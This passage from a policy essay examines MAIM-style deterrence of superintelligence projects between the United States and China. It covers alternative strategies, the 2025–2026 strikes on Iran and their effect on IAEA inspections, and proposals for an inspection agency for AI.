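Delaney later broke the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage, and gave each a rough probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence: 70 per cent.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: 60 per cent.
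3. If both hold, the United States will back down to avoid a world war: 60 per cent.

Multiplying these probabilities, which are one researcher's judgments, gives about 25 per cent. The exercise shows how much has to go right. It also separates a forecast from a recommendation, since someone could expect China to behave this way and still think the danger of nuclear war made the system a bad one to encourage.

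Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up its own, and make its AI industry and society much harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and do not try to slow AI down.

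Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so that no single moment lets one country disarm the rest. If progress is sudden instead, a promise not to attack may not hold. His plan would also make international limits harder to check, because it includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. Abecassis would instead draw red lines much earlier, around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. That would delay some of AI's benefits, and it is closer to the limits in MIRI's treaties than to MAIM.

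### What bombing did to inspection in Iran

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 are the nearest real example of what MAIM threatens. On 12 June, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States later joined the twelve-day campaign. The targets included a tunnel network at Isfahan where diplomats believe the new plant is. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

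The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but Iran still bars inspectors from the bombed sites, and the inspectors still cannot account for its highly enriched uranium. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether the plant contained nuclear material.

A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities again came under attack, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. When the Board met on 19 November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors away. Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information,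 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

The case supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will attack a programme they fear without waiting for the Security Council. It also supports critics who say that sabotage leaves much of a programme intact. Bombing the buildings was easier than accounting for the uranium, and a trained AI model is even easier to move than uranium because it can be copied onto portable drives. After an attack on a data centre, outsiders might not know how many copies existed.

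Iran is a poor guide to whether the United States and China would attack each other, because it had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Brundage's conclusion about an IAEA for AI

Miles Brundage wrote his essay on Iran during the bombing. He likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks inspectors could monitor the chip supply more easily than the nuclear supply chain. The agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. The IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but this did not prevent a war.

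Brundage attributes part of the trouble to a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than establish whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. AI inspectors might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

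The other difficulty is that there may be little time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year from a weapon, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though others may take months. He concludes that an agency may eventually be necessary to check compliance with basic standards that nearly everyone accepts, such as keeping AI from going rogue. The agency could not, on its own, tell governments what to do about a state that refused to follow the rules.

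### Whether deterrence can replace verification

MAIM offers a way to deal with a state that refuses to cooperate, but it still needs some of what an inspectorate provides. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. Fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to build such a system. Delaney agrees that a lasting arrangement depends on verification, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first.

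Verification also matters to the threatened state. A threat gives it a reason to hold back only if it expects its rivals to leave it alone when it does, and rivals who are guessing cannot offer much assurance. Inspectors could supply the evidence, but the IAEA was still working in Iran, with a visit planned for that day, when the bombing began. Before opening its data centres, a government would probably want the other states to promise to wait for the inspectors' findings. The states would then have to agree on what the inspectors were looking for and who would judge the result. MAIM in its simplest form leaves both decisions to each state.
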